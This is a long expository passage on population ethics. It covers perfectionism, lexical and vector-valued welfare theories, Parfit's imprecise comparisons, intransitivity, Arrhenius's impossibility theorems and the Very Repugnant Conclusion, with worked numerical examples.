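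Parfit extended the idea to populations and called it perfectionism. A perfectionist holds that losing any of the best things in life makes a change bad, even if the change greatly benefits people on balance. Parfit meant the best kinds of creative activity, aesthetic experience and personal relationships. Suppose that Mozart's music disappears in the first step from A towards Z, Haydn's in the second, then Venice, then Verona. Parfit thought that a perfectionist must object at the first step. Near Z, the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and nobody could plausibly refuse great benefits to the worst off just to prevent its replacement by an even worse performance.

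Perfectionism differs from the Elitist View, which gives priority to the best-off people. Perfectionists care about what the world contains, regardless of who has it. Parfit found Z less repugnant if everyone in it has one of the best experiences once in their life, even though the rest of their life is "muzak and potatoes".

Parfit was never comfortable with perfectionism. Cardinal Newman believed that extreme agony for all mankind would be less bad than a single venial sin, and it would be appalling for a perfectionist to rank art above the relief of suffering in the same way. Parfit rejected that ranking and set the problem aside, because nobody in the populations he was comparing suffers greatly. He wrote that perfectionism sometimes seemed "crazy" to him, but he saw no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

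### A break somewhere in the chain

Huemer objected, using Mozart and Haydn as his example, that the best things in life shade gradually into the mediocre. The spectrum argument makes this difficulty precise with a chain of 90 steps down from lives at level 100. If enough lives at the top are better than any number at the bottom, then somewhere in the chain enough lives at one level must be better than any number at the next level down.

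If there were no such neighbouring levels, then for any number of lives at one level, some number at the next level down would be at least as good. Repeating this step 90 times would give a number of lives at the bottom at least as good as the population at the top. So the break must come somewhere, perhaps between levels 51 and 49. Lives on either side of it might differ only by a few pleasant afternoons a year, yet no number of extra people at the lower level could make up for the loss of those afternoons.

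Lexical views are also difficult to restrict to large numbers of excellent lives. Most people attracted to these views want to say that billions of excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, but not that one excellent life is better than any number of drab ones. Nebel, adapting a proof by Karsten Klint Jensen, shows that the first claim implies the second if we accept three assumptions: transitivity, separability (people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking), and completeness (of any two populations, one is better or they are equally good).

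If separability holds, either enough drab lives can always outweigh excellent ones, or a single excellent life is better than any number of drab lives. Suppose instead that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, but that a million drab lives are at least as good as one excellent life. By separability, we can replace one excellent life with a million drab ones in any population without making it worse. Doing this ten billion times leaves 10¹⁶ drab lives that are at least as good as the ten billion excellent ones, which contradicts the first assumption. The same reasoning applies at the break in the chain, where one life at level 51 would have to be better than trillions at 49.

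This proof does not apply to perfectionism, because perfectionism is not separable. Whether a change removes Mozart's music from the world depends on whether anyone elsewhere still listens to it. This means that distant people who are unaffected by a choice can alter which outcome is better, as on the average view.

Nebel answers the chain by arguing that the break is vague, like the line between being bald and not being bald. The puzzle such lines create is called the sorites paradox. In 1986 Parfit had denied that his own step-by-step argument was of this kind, because a sorites argument relies on steps that each make no difference, while each step in his argument makes things better. Nebel instead locates the sorites in the premise that if enough lives at one level are better than any number of drab lives, so are enough lives at the next level down. This premise makes the break seem incredible.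 It sounds right at every step but cannot be true at all of them. The same applies to the premise that any life only marginally worse than an excellent one is itself excellent.

He adds that total utilitarians must also draw a line, since a nanosecond of mild pleasure can separate a life just worth living from one just not worth living. This comparison gives the lexical view only limited support, because the lexical break falls between two lives that are both well worth living, not at zero.

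### Adding up welfare that is not a single number

Nebel argues that a total utilitarian can hold a lexical view. Deriving the Repugnant Conclusion requires both that more welfare is better and that welfare has the Archimedean property of the real numbers, meaning that enough small amounts add up to more than any large one. Nebel follows the economist Amartya Sen in suggesting that welfare might be a vector, or list of numbers, rather than a single number.

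In the simplest version each life has two numbers. The first, i, measures important goods, which might include friendship, knowledge and achievement. The second, t, measures trivial ones such as mild sensory pleasure. We can add such lists one component at a time:

(i₁, t₁) + (i₂, t₂) = (i₁ + i₂, t₁ + t₂)

We compare two sums first by their important goods, and use the trivial ones only to break a tie. Suppose A has ten billion people at (1, 50) and Z has 10²⁰ people at (0, 0.1).

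| Population | Sum of important goods | Sum of trivial goods |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 500 billion |
| Z | 0 | 10 billion billion |

A has the larger sum of welfare because adding people to Z, however many, raises only its second number and leaves the first at zero. Every life still counts, nobody's welfare has diminishing value, and the better outcome is still the one with more total welfare. The theory is therefore a form of total utilitarianism that does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion, so the objection that total utilitarianism implies it depends on a further assumption about what welfare is like. The same structure also avoids the mirror-image conclusion that enough lives very slightly worse than nothing would be worse than billions of lives of torture.

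Nebel admits that his solution depends on finding a theory of welfare with this structure, and he does not defend a particular one. A hedonist who puts all pleasures and pains on one scale cannot use it. Jesper Ryberg objects that the problem may reappear among the important goods. If people can have a millionth of a unit of i, a vast population with a millionth each would be better than A, and their lives might be almost as dreary as those in Z. Nebel replies that some important goods may be all or nothing, such as being autonomous or having a meaningful life. Others may require a combination of things. James Griffin's list, for example, includes satisfying personal relations, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile, appreciation of great beauty and the chance to accomplish something, and anyone who has all of these already has quite a good life.

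The tie-breaking rule has the extreme consequence, described above, that one excellent life is better than any number of drab ones. To avoid it, Nebel gives up completeness and adds two thresholds, Δ for important goods and δ for trivial goods. A gain in important goods of more than Δ outweighs any loss of trivial goods. A smaller gain outweighs only a limited loss, up to δ ÷ Δ trivial units for each important unit. If the trivial loss exceeds that limit, neither outcome is better and they are not equally good.

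Suppose each excellent life is (1, 0) and each drab life is (0, 1), with Δ = 5 and δ = 1,000. One important unit can then outweigh up to 200 trivial ones.

| Excellent lives | Better than | Incomparable with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fewer than 200 drab lives | more than 200 drab lives |
| 5 | fewer than 1,000 drab lives | more than 1,000 drab lives |
| 6 or more | any number of drab lives | no number of drab lives |

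One excellent life is no longer better than a trillion drab ones, but it is not worse either. If some number of drab lives were better than one excellent life, we could again replace excellent lives one at a time until we reached the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who accepts separability and transitivity but rejects that conclusion must therefore hold that no number of drab lives is better than a single excellent life.

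Nebel finds this much easier to accept than the claim that the single life is better. Suppose we can either spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or cure a vast number of minor headaches. He thinks either choice would be permissible, but that curing the headaches would be wrong if we could instead spare her a year of torture. Many total utilitarians would think curing the headaches permissible even then, and some of their critics would think it wrong even if the alternative were to spare her only a few hours. In a footnote, Nebel says he now seriously doubts whether two things can be incomparable in this way. If they can't, his theory becomes the extreme version.

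### Small risks

Real-life choices offer only a chance of important goods, and Huemer has argued that this is a problem for lexical views. As Nebel presents the objection, one charity is certain to give a very large number of people a tiny benefit, such as a tube of anti-itch ointment. Another has some probability p of achieving something important, such as freeing enslaved children. If p is 1, the lexical view favours the second charity however many people the first would help. Huemer asks what happens when p is lower.

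If any chance above zero is enough for the lexical ranking to apply, we should give everything to organisations with a vanishingly small chance of doing something important. If only certainty is enough, the ranking never affects a decision, since no charity is certain to succeed. A cut-off in between, say 10 percent, gives conflicting answers depending on whether we consider charities separately or together. Suppose two charities each have an independent 9 percent chance of freeing the children. Each falls below the cut-off, so we should give to neither on its own, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 17 percent, so we should give to both.

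Nebel's theory multiplies each component of welfare by its probability and then applies the thresholds. Above some probability we must support the important charity, and below it we may support either. The two charities then create a milder oddity, in which we have a duty to fund both but no duty to fund either one alone. He compares this to promising a friend to give each of her two children a cookie. Having eaten one of the cookies, you have already broken your promise, and may do no further wrong by eating the other. (The second child might see it differently.)

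However, the threshold theory always permits pursuing an important good, no matter how slim the chance of achieving it or how many people lose a guaranteed benefit. This conflicts with Minimal Prudence, the principle Nebel used to argue that a guaranteed modest life would be better for Sally than a reckless gamble on a wonderful one. On the threshold theory, neither is better. Nebel acknowledges the conflict and says he finds the principle very hard to reject.

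His defence is that tiny probabilities cause trouble for anyone who maximises expected value. In one example, we must choose whether a demon tortures 10³⁰¹ people for certain or tosses a coin until it lands heads, up to some maximum number of tosses. With the coin, the demon tortures 2 people if heads comes up on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The coin will almost certainly lead to far fewer victims. But each possible toss adds one to the expected number, since 2ᵐ people times a probability of 1 in 2ᵐ is 1. If the maximum is high enough, the expected number exceeds 10³⁰¹, so maximising expected value requires choosing the certain torture of 10³⁰¹ people. Total utilitarians who use expected value therefore also have a problem with small probabilities, but that does not make the lexical theory's permissiveness about Sally more attractive.

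### Imprecise comparisons

Thirty years after his essay on perfectionism, Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, proposed an answer to the chain that does not need a break between neighbours. It relies on the rough comparability he had earlier illustrated with the novelist and the two poets. Einstein and Bach, for example, can hardly be exactly equal as geniuses, because then the slightest additional achievement by Einstein would have made him the greater. Parfit calls them imprecisely equal, and takes this to be a fact about their achievements that would remain even if we knew everything about them. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Ruth Chang, who suggested this kind of case, compares Parfit's idea with her notion of parity.

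The spectrum argument assumes that for any population there is a larger and slightly worse-off one that is better. Parfit denies this. He thinks the larger population is not better than the smaller one, but it need not be worse either, because the two may be imprecisely equal. Since "not better than" is not transitive when comparisons are imprecise, the first population in the spectrum can be better than the last.

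A simple model shows how this works, though Parfit distrusted such numbers. Suppose that extra people can never settle a comparison between welfare levels, and that a population is better than a larger one if and only if its welfare is more than 20 points higher. Then, in a chain of increasingly large populations, one with welfare of 100 is not better than one at 95, and the one at 95 is not better than one at 90, but the one at 100 is better than one at 75. No two neighbouring populations differ greatly in value, and "better than" remains transitive.

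Parfit illustrates the point with imaginary people who stop developing at different ages. The best lives of people who stop at 12 are not lexically better than those of people who stop at 11, and so on down to the age of one. But the best lives of adults are lexically better than those of people who remain babies. A similar chain leads back through evolution to the earliest sentient animals. If every step were an improvement, enough animals with slight pleasures, like those of lizards basking in the sun, would be better than many humans living the best possible human lives.

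Broome denies that there is a paradox. He calls Parfit's version of the argument a "continuum fallacy", in which a weak premise seems to imply a repugnant conclusion. The premise needs care because a series of ever smaller drops in quality of life might never get near Z. But a defender of the argument can state the premise for drops of 5 percent, and many people would still accept it.

Even at the first step, Parfit's answer requires him to deny that a trillion people at level 95 would be better than ten billion at 100. He accepts this implausible result because he thinks an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion.

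That standard is harder to meet when other premises support the step. In a version Parfit constructed, N is the number of people in A.

| World | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| A | N people at 100 |
| Raised A Plus | N people at 101, and a million times as many at 95 |
| B | as many people as in Raised A Plus, all at 99 |

Parfit agrees that Raised A Plus is better than A. To stop the argument, he has to deny that B is better than Raised A Plus, although for every person who is 2 points worse off in B, a million are 4 points better off. He claims that the two worlds are imprecisely equal because the best lives are slightly worse in B. He admits that this claim is not plausible in itself, but defends it as less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

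Parfit has a better reply to arguments like Huemer's, which reach the low-welfare world in a single large step. When the best-off people fall from level 200 to level 2, art, science and deep love vanish, and Parfit can say that this loss makes the new world worse even though welfare is greater in total and more equal. He adds that we might still have a duty to bring about the worse world for the sake of the people in it. Someone who accepts this can keep a strong principle about helping the worse off, as a principle about what to do rather than about which world is better.

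Parfit first attributed the imprecision to the difference in population size, but changed his mind after reading Arrhenius's criticism. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius replies to the revised version, which attributes the imprecision to a conflict between values such as quality of life and total welfare. He finds no such conflict between Raised A Plus and B. If the people who rise from 95 to 99 do so because they have better music, friendships and so on, then B has more of the best things in total and on average, and only the best off lose some quality, slightly. If instead the two worlds contain exactly the same good things and differ only in how pain is distributed, there is no loss of quality to weigh against the gain in welfare.

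Pain causes a deeper problem. One of Parfit's own examples is Roller-Coaster Z, in which everyone enjoys all the good things found in A but also suffers so much that life is barely worth living. He sets this version aside and discusses Drab Z, whose inhabitants have only slight pleasures. Arrhenius argues that Parfit cannot treat the two differently. Roller-Coaster Z keeps the best things, so their loss cannot prevent it from being better than A. If it is better than A, then so is a Drab Z of the same size in which everyone is slightly better off, since that Drab Z is surely better than Roller-Coaster Z.

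Parfit could deny that drab lives can be better than lives containing the best things. But a life could contain sixty splendid years and then enough horrible suffering to make it slightly worse than nothing overall. A drab life that is worth living is better than that. Adding a few happy days could make the first life barely worth living, and it is hard to believe that no drab life would then be better than it.

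Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, gives another argument against the appeal to the best things in life. He imagines a population A of ten billion blue whales, each of which feeds on krill for eighty years, is never hungry or worried, and accumulates 1,000 units of happiness. Population Z contains vast numbers of ordinary people, who spend a third of their lives asleep, a third depressed or afraid, and a third quite happy, ending with one unit each. Because the people may love Mozart and the whales know nothing of him, the appeal to higher goods gives no reason to prefer A and, if anything, favours Z. Tännsjö concludes that Parfit's objection concerns the loss of higher goods and has little to do with large numbers of lives barely worth living.

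He recommends giving higher pleasures extra weight instead of lexical priority. If they count a thousand times as much, Z has to be a thousand times larger to compensate for losing them, and the Repugnant Conclusion still follows.

The whale example shows that a lexical view gives only partial protection against the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who thinks that the whales, too, are better than any number of people with lives barely worth living needs some other reason for thinking so. But the example does not show that the conclusion is true. The conclusion is a claim about every possible A, so, as Tännsjö grants, it is false if there is even one A that no Z could be better than. On a lexical view, the human population that Parfit had in mind may be such an A.

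### Giving up transitivity

Temkin and Rachels accept every step of the spectrum argument but still rank A above Z, by denying that "better than" is transitive. Temkin argues for this in *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996), and Rachels in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (1998). Their reason is that different considerations seem to decide different comparisons, such as length when two lives are almost equally good from day to day, and quality when one is ecstatic and the other barely pleasant.

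"Taller than" is transitive because a person's height stays the same whomever we compare her with. If every outcome likewise had a fixed amount of goodness, "better than" would be transitive too. Temkin argues that the considerations relevant to judging an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. If he is right, A can be better than Z even though every step in the chain from A to Z is an improvement.

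A trader can exploit someone who acts on these judgements, using the kind of money pump that Huemer described. Suppose a woman is due to live fifty years at welfare level 100. A trader offers her, for a dollar, a life ten times as long at level 95. She thinks this is better and pays. He repeats the offer, each time with a life ten times longer and welfare 5 percent lower. After 90 trades she faces 5 × 10⁹¹ years at a level just under 1. She considers this much worse than her original fifty years, so she pays another dollar to have those back. She has now spent 91 dollars and has the same life she started with.

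She could foresee this and stop partway, perhaps at a life she still prefers to the original fifty years. But then she has to turn down a trade she believes would improve her life. She faces the same difficulty if the trader offers all 91 lives at once and lets her choose one for free, because whichever she picks, another on the list is better. A planner choosing among the populations in the chain would be in the same position. Judging A better than Z would not be enough reason to choose A, because the next population in the chain is better than A.

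Giving up transitivity also does not remove the break in the chain. Enough lives at level 100 are supposed to be better than any number at the bottom. This cannot be true of lives one step above the bottom, since by hypothesis some larger number of the lowest lives is always better. So, going down the chain, there must be a last level at which it is true, just above one at which it is false. This reasoning does not use transitivity. Nebel notes Pummer's argument that the reasons for accepting the small steps also count against such a break. Temkin and Rachels could reply that the break is vague, but Nebel makes the same reply on behalf of views that keep transitivity.

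## Impossibility theorems and stronger versions of the problem

Every theory considered so far either implies the Repugnant Conclusion or has some other drawback. Several proofs, called impossibility theorems, seem to show that no theory can avoid both. Each theorem takes several individually plausible conditions on how to rank populations and proves that no ranking can meet them all. The Mere Addition Paradox is an informal result of this kind, and Arrhenius has proved the best-known formal ones.

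Earlier theorems assumed that mere addition never makes a population worse, which average and critical-level theorists deny. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) does not rely on this principle. It assumes that some lives are better than others for the people who live them, but not that we can say by how much. It also allows that two populations may be incomparable, and that values such as fairness and liberty may matter as well as welfare. It does assume transitivity.

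### Arrhenius's five conditions

Each condition applies when other things are equal.

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Non-Sadism: adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding any number of people with lives worse than nothing.
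- Minimal Inequality Aversion: if the best-off people lose and the worst-off people gain until everyone is equal, this does not make things worse, provided that there are enough of the worst-off.
- Minimal Non-Extreme Priority: for some number of people, lifting one person from slightly below neutral to a life barely worth living does not make up for that many people falling from very high welfare to lives barely worth living.
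- Quality Addition: for some group of people with very high welfare, adding that group is at least as good as adding any number of people with lives barely worth living.

Non-Sadism rules out the Sadistic Conclusion, and Quality Addition rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. Both conditions, like Non-Extreme Priority, hold no matter who else exists, as long as the choice doesn't affect them.

Any four of the conditions are compatible. Arrhenius shows this by naming, for each condition, a theory that violates it and satisfies the rest.

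| Condition | Theory that violates only this condition |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | all populations are equally good |
| Non-Sadism | critical-level utilitarianism |
| Minimal Inequality Aversion | maximax, which looks only at the best-off person |
| Minimal Non-Extreme Priority | maximin, which looks only at the worst-off person |
| Quality Addition | total utilitarianism |

### The proof on small populations

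Three of the conditions refer to a large enough number of people without specifying the number. To keep the example small, suppose that two people at level 100 are enough for Quality Addition and three are enough for Non-Extreme Priority. Suppose also that 500 of the worst-off are enough for Inequality Aversion when there are five people at the top. Lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are all barely worth living.

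| Population | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| P | 5 at 100, and 1 at −1 |
| Q | 5 at 100, and 500 at 1 |
| R | 505 at 2 |
| S | 505 at 3 |
| T | 2 at 100, and 4 at 3 |

1. Q is at least as good as P. Both contain five people at 100. Q also has 500 people with lives worth living, while P has one person whose life is worse than nothing, so this follows from Non-Sadism.
2. R is at least as good as Q. The five best-off people fall to level 2, the other 500 rise to it, and everyone ends up equal, as Inequality Aversion requires.
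3. S is better than R by Egalitarian Dominance.
4. T is at least as good as S. Both contain four people at 3. T adds two people at 100 and S adds 501 at 3, so this follows from Quality Addition.
5. P is at least as good as T. Both contain two people at 100. Going from P to T would lift one person from −1 to 3 but drop three people from 100 to 3, and Non-Extreme Priority implies that this is no improvement.

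So P is at least as good as T, T is at least as good as S, S is better than R, R is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as P. By transitivity, P is better than itself, which is impossible.

The particular numbers don't matter. If it takes ten billion people at 100, rather than two, to match any number of drab lives, Inequality Aversion may require far more than 500 people at the bottom of Q, which would make R and S larger too. But Quality Addition covers any number of drab lives, so T is still at least as good as S.

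Every theory must reject at least one of the five comparisons. Total utilitarianism ranks S above T because the total is 1,515 in S and 212 in T. Average utilitarianism ranks P above Q because the average is about 83 in P and about 2 in Q. Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 10 also ranks P above Q, because the value is 439 for P and −4,050 for Q. Lexical views deny that R is at least as good as Q if they hold that no number of small gains makes up for the loss of five excellent lives.

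The theorem does not show which condition is false. Arrhenius takes results like this to mean that our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent, and that there may be no moral theory we can justify. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, instead treats the four conditions other than Quality Addition as premises and derives a version of the Repugnant Conclusion from them. The logic is the same, but this version gives anyone who is surer of those four conditions than of Quality Addition an argument for accepting repugnant additions.

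Someone who denied transitivity could accept all five comparisons without contradiction. But Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, replies that he can restate the theorems in terms of what one ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. In the restated version, an agent who had to bring about one of P, Q, R, S and T would do wrong whichever she picked.

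Arrhenius also compares his theorems with the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow's problem arises even with a fixed population, if we cannot compare one person's welfare with another's. The usual remedy is to allow such comparisons, but this doesn't avoid Arrhenius's theorems, because they hold even if we have complete information about each person's welfare.

### Small steps in welfare

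Critics have tried to avoid the theorems' conclusions by questioning their assumptions about welfare. Inequality Aversion allows a few people to lose excellent lives so that many others can gain a little, which a lexical theorist will reject. In his 2011 theorem, Arrhenius replaces it with a weaker condition called Non-Elitism. Roughly, gains to enough worse-off people can make up for a slight loss to one of the best-off, provided each of them gains at least as much as that person loses and everyone affected ends up at the same level.

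Thomas shows how these slight losses add up to a large one. Suppose for simplicity that one gainer is enough to make up for each loser, and that the population starts with one person at 100 and a vast number at 1. In the first step, the top person drops to 99 and one of the others rises to 99. In the second, both drop to 98 and two more people rise from 1 to join them. The group doubles with each step, so after 98 steps about 3 × 10²⁹ people live at level 2. Inequality Aversion requires only that this number be finite, however large it is.

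This works only if a finite number of slight steps connects any two welfare levels, an assumption Arrhenius calls Finite Fine-grainedness. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, he explains that a slight step might be a minor pain, or the loss of a minute or two of life. The steps needn't be the same size or kind. If we keep making an excellent life slightly worse in such ways, it seems we must eventually reach a life barely worth living.

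Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, argues that Arrhenius has not given enough support for the assumption that a finite number of slight steps can bridge any difference in welfare. He considers welfare levels that consist of pairs of whole numbers, where the first number always takes priority. The level (1, 2) is slightly higher than (1, 1), and (1, 3) is slightly higher again, but no finite number of such steps reaches (2, 1). Arrhenius had suggested that welfare does not come in infinitely fine gradations. Carlson points out that this is also true of his pairs, since each pair has a next one up and a next one down, so Arrhenius's suggestion does not establish the assumption.

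If Carlson is right, some rankings of populations satisfy all the conditions of the 2011 theorem as Arrhenius informally describes them. Non-Elitism concerns only slight losses, so it does not apply to a fall from one first number to the next. Carlson thinks the objection applies to all of Arrhenius's theorems. The 1999 theorem assumes Inequality Aversion as a separate condition instead of deriving it through small steps. But as Thomas notes, the condition is much less compelling if some welfare differences are categorically more important than others. *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018) likewise concludes that the theorems fall short of their goal.

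Denying Finite Fine-grainedness leads back to lexical theories and their problems. It also requires a good that people cannot lose gradually, but friendship, knowledge and achievement all seem to come in degrees. *Theravāda Buddhism, Finite Fine-grainedness, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2025) gives the example of awakening, the goal of Buddhist practice, and concludes more generally that a plausible denial of the assumption needs a good with rather esoteric properties. Someone who believes in awakening may be able to name such a good, but most critics of total utilitarianism had more ordinary goods in mind.

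Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, suggests that vagueness about value could be a way out of the theorems, or at least make them less damaging. Applied to Non-Elitism, this is much the same reply that Nebel uses to defend a lexical break. It explains why people might wrongly believe Non-Elitism, but anyone who gives this reply must still accept that the condition is false in at least one case.

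### Adding people to an unaffected population

Quality Addition covers cases in which we add people to a population that the choice doesn't affect. Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson use such cases to make a different argument in *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021). They claim that theories designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion imply versions of it when people are added to an unaffected population.

Suppose that 1,000 people live at −10 and nobody can help them. We can choose whom to add.

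| Added people | Total afterwards | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at 100 | −9,000 | about −8.9 |
| 2,000 at 1 | −8,000 | about −2.7 |
| 1,000 at 0 | −10,000 | −5 |

Average utilitarianism ranks adding the 2,000 drab lives above adding the ten excellent ones. So does total utilitarianism, because the drab lives add 2,000 points and the excellent ones only 1,000. But average utilitarianism also ranks adding 1,000 lives at exactly zero above adding the ten excellent ones. Total utilitarianism doesn't, because lives at zero add nothing to the total, so average utilitarianism has the more repugnant implication in this last comparison.

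Bill Anglin noticed in 1977 that the average view sometimes leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Spears and Budolfson generalise the point. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) count a theory as implying the conclusion if, for any number of excellent lives and any small positive welfare level, there is some number of lives at that level and some existing population such that adding the low-welfare lives to that population would be better than adding the excellent ones. The existing population may be empty, which gives Parfit's original case.

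Their proof relies mainly on two properties. The first is that if we keep adding people at one welfare level to a population, that level eventually determines how well off the population is considered overall. The second is that a larger population in which everyone is equally well off is better than a smaller one in which everyone is worse off, as long as welfare in the larger one is positive.

For example, if we start with a million people at 0.1, adding ten people at 100 leaves the average at about 0.1. Adding ten million people at 1 instead raises the average to about 0.9 and gives a larger population. Any theory with both properties will prefer the second addition if the numbers are large enough, even if it doesn't rank populations by their average. The argument would still work if we added a million very happy people instead of ten, since we could start with a larger population at 0.1.

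The result covers total, average and diminishing-value utilitarianism, including versions that give priority to the worse off or count inequality as bad. It extends to critical-level utilitarianism only if we measure welfare from the critical level and treat a life just above that level as barely positive. Maximin and lexical views lack the first property, because on them a small part of the population can matter more than all the rest.

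Budolfson and Spears argue that the remaining theories have repugnant implications of their own. On a lexical view, giving one person one more minute of opera could matter more than whether everyone else has a pleasant but drab life or a life containing only severe intestinal pain. This is a serious problem for a view that classes all pain as trivial, but a lexical theorist could avoid it by counting severe suffering as important too, or by adopting Nebel's thresholds, on which a very small gain in important goods doesn't outweigh every other loss.

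There is also good reason to doubt that the average view's verdicts are as repugnant as choosing Z in Parfit's case. Adding people at 1 can raise a lower average towards 1, but never above it. The drab addition is therefore better on this view only if the average would still be below 1 after adding the excellent lives. In Parfit's case, choosing Z means giving up a world in which everyone is very happy. Here, most people have poor lives whichever group we add, and Z is never better than a world like A on the average view.

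A critic can also object to how Spears and Budolfson widen the definition. Total utilitarianism prefers enough drab lives to any number of excellent ones no matter who else exists, if anyone, while the average view does so only for some existing populations. A theory that always gives a repugnant verdict is plausibly worse than one that sometimes does.

Spears and Budolfson can reply that an empty background is the unusual case, because real choices always add people to a world that already has a past. They also point out that Parfit described many different cases as versions of the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who accepts separability has a reason to take cases with a background population seriously, because if Z is worse than A, separability implies that adding Z is worse than adding A no matter who else exists. Average utilitarians can use their verdict on A and Z to excuse their verdicts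 on those cases only by relying on their theory not being separable, which is a common objection to it.

Budolfson and Spears conclude from this that the Repugnant Conclusion counts against no theory, because no plausible theory avoids it. But a problem that many theories share may still be a problem for each of them. Arrhenius starts from a similar conflict and infers that there may be no satisfactory theory. Budolfson and Spears's argument does weaken the claim that we should choose the average view over the total view because only the total view has repugnant implications.

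### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Nobody in Parfit's drab Z suffers. Arrhenius describes a worse comparison, the Very Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people and any number of people with terrible lives, a population made up of the people with terrible lives and enough others whose lives are barely worth living is better than the very happy population.

Total utilitarianism implies this as well. Suppose A has ten billion people at welfare level 100, for a total of 1 trillion. Ten billion people at −100 have a total of −1 trillion. To offset this suffering and exceed A's total, the people with lives barely worth living must add more than 2 trillion. At 0.1 each, that requires more than 20 trillion people. Worse suffering, or more people suffering, only increases the number required.

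Arrhenius thinks the Very Repugnant Conclusion is much harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who accepts Z can say that everyone there has a life worth living, and that there are far more of them than in A. The Very Repugnant Conclusion also involves ten billion people for whom it would have been better never to live, and the benefits that are supposed to justify their suffering go to other people, who each gain very little. So one could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

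However, it is not easy to accept one and stop there. Thomas reconstructs an argument by Arrhenius that leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion in three stages.

| Stage | People and welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 at 100 | 1,000 |
| After benign addition | the same 10 at 102, and 2,030 more at 1 | 3,050 |
| After a trade-off | 30 at 102, 2,000 at 1, and 10 at −100 | 4,060 |
| After levelling | 2,030 at 3, and 10 at −100 | 5,090 |

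The first stage is like the first step in Huemer's proof. In the second stage, ten of the newcomers fall from 1 to −100 while twenty others rise from 1 to 102. In the third, the thirty best-off people lose so that 2,000 others can gain, which follows from a slightly stronger version of Non-Elitism. The people in torment gain nothing from this change.

The second stage is the hardest to accept. Arrhenius derives it from the condition that lifting enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones at least makes up for one other person's slight loss. If this holds at every welfare level, we can apply it 101 times to move someone from welfare 1 to −100, with more people gaining excellent lives each time. Someone persuaded by Huemer's argument must therefore either find a reason to reject this kind of trade or accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion too.

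Arrhenius's 2011 theorem strengthens the challenge by replacing Quality Addition with a condition that allows the Repugnant Conclusion but rules out the very repugnant version, including when other, unaffected people exist. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is therefore not enough to satisfy all of his conditions. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and repaired it. In the corrected version, the unaffected population depends on how many people suffer and how badly, but Thomas thinks this hardly makes the result less repugnant.

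A total utilitarian can reply that much of the problem arises even when no new people are created. If ten billion people fell from 0 to −100 and 20 trillion existing people each gained slightly more than 0.05, total welfare would rise. Anyone who adds up benefits without limit must approve of this change too. Budolfson and Spears note that many welfarists already accept such results for populations of a fixed size. This reply shows that the objection applies to adding up welfare in general, but it doesn't weaken the objection, because many people would also reject the trade among existing people.

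### Giving suffering extra weight

Giving suffering a fixed multiple of the weight of happiness does not avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If each point of suffering counts ten times as much, the ten billion people at −100 count as −10 trillion, and the number of people at 0.1 needed to make this population better than A rises from 20 trillion to 110 trillion. Even a multiplier of a million would only raise that number to a larger finite one.

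A critical level above 0.1 stops those lives from outweighing anything, but lives just above the critical level create a similar problem. If the level is 10, A has a value of 900 billion and the people at −100 have a value of −1.1 trillion, so adding more than 20 trillion people at 10.1 makes the second population better than A. Lives at 10.1 may be good enough to make this conclusion less repugnant, but the suffering is just as bad.

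A theory can avoid the conclusion completely only if it implies that no number of small benefits can outweigh terrible suffering. It could place a limit on the value of good lives and count bad lives in full, but this leads to Parfit's Absurd Conclusion. Negative utilitarianism is another option, but it ranks an empty world above any world that contains suffering.

Views of this kind offer a direct answer to Arrhenius. In an essay published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, a proponent calls the theorems "non-issues" for such views. Most of the theorems assume that greater happiness for people who are already doing well can make up for someone else's negative welfare. The writer thinks such trades are wrong and that a good theory should reject them. In the example with five populations, this means denying that P is at least as good as T. But the person in P is only at −1, so lifting her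 to 3 would have to matter more than keeping any number of people at 100. The claim that happiness cannot outweigh suffering is easier to believe about torture than about a life only slightly worse than nothing.

A more moderate view makes only extreme suffering impossible to outweigh. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, examines lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, on which some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes things worse, however many happy lives are also added. If lives at −100 are below this threshold, the view avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It can still imply the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion, because it may add up welfare in the usual way when no life is below the threshold.

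Without endorsing the view, Mogensen shows that it follows from two claims many people find plausible. The first is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives only slightly below neutral. The second is that enough lives only slightly below neutral can outweigh any group of good lives. Given completeness, transitivity and separability, the first claim implies that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lives only slightly below neutral. The parallel result for good lives is that, on a lexical view, one excellent life is better than any number of drab ones.

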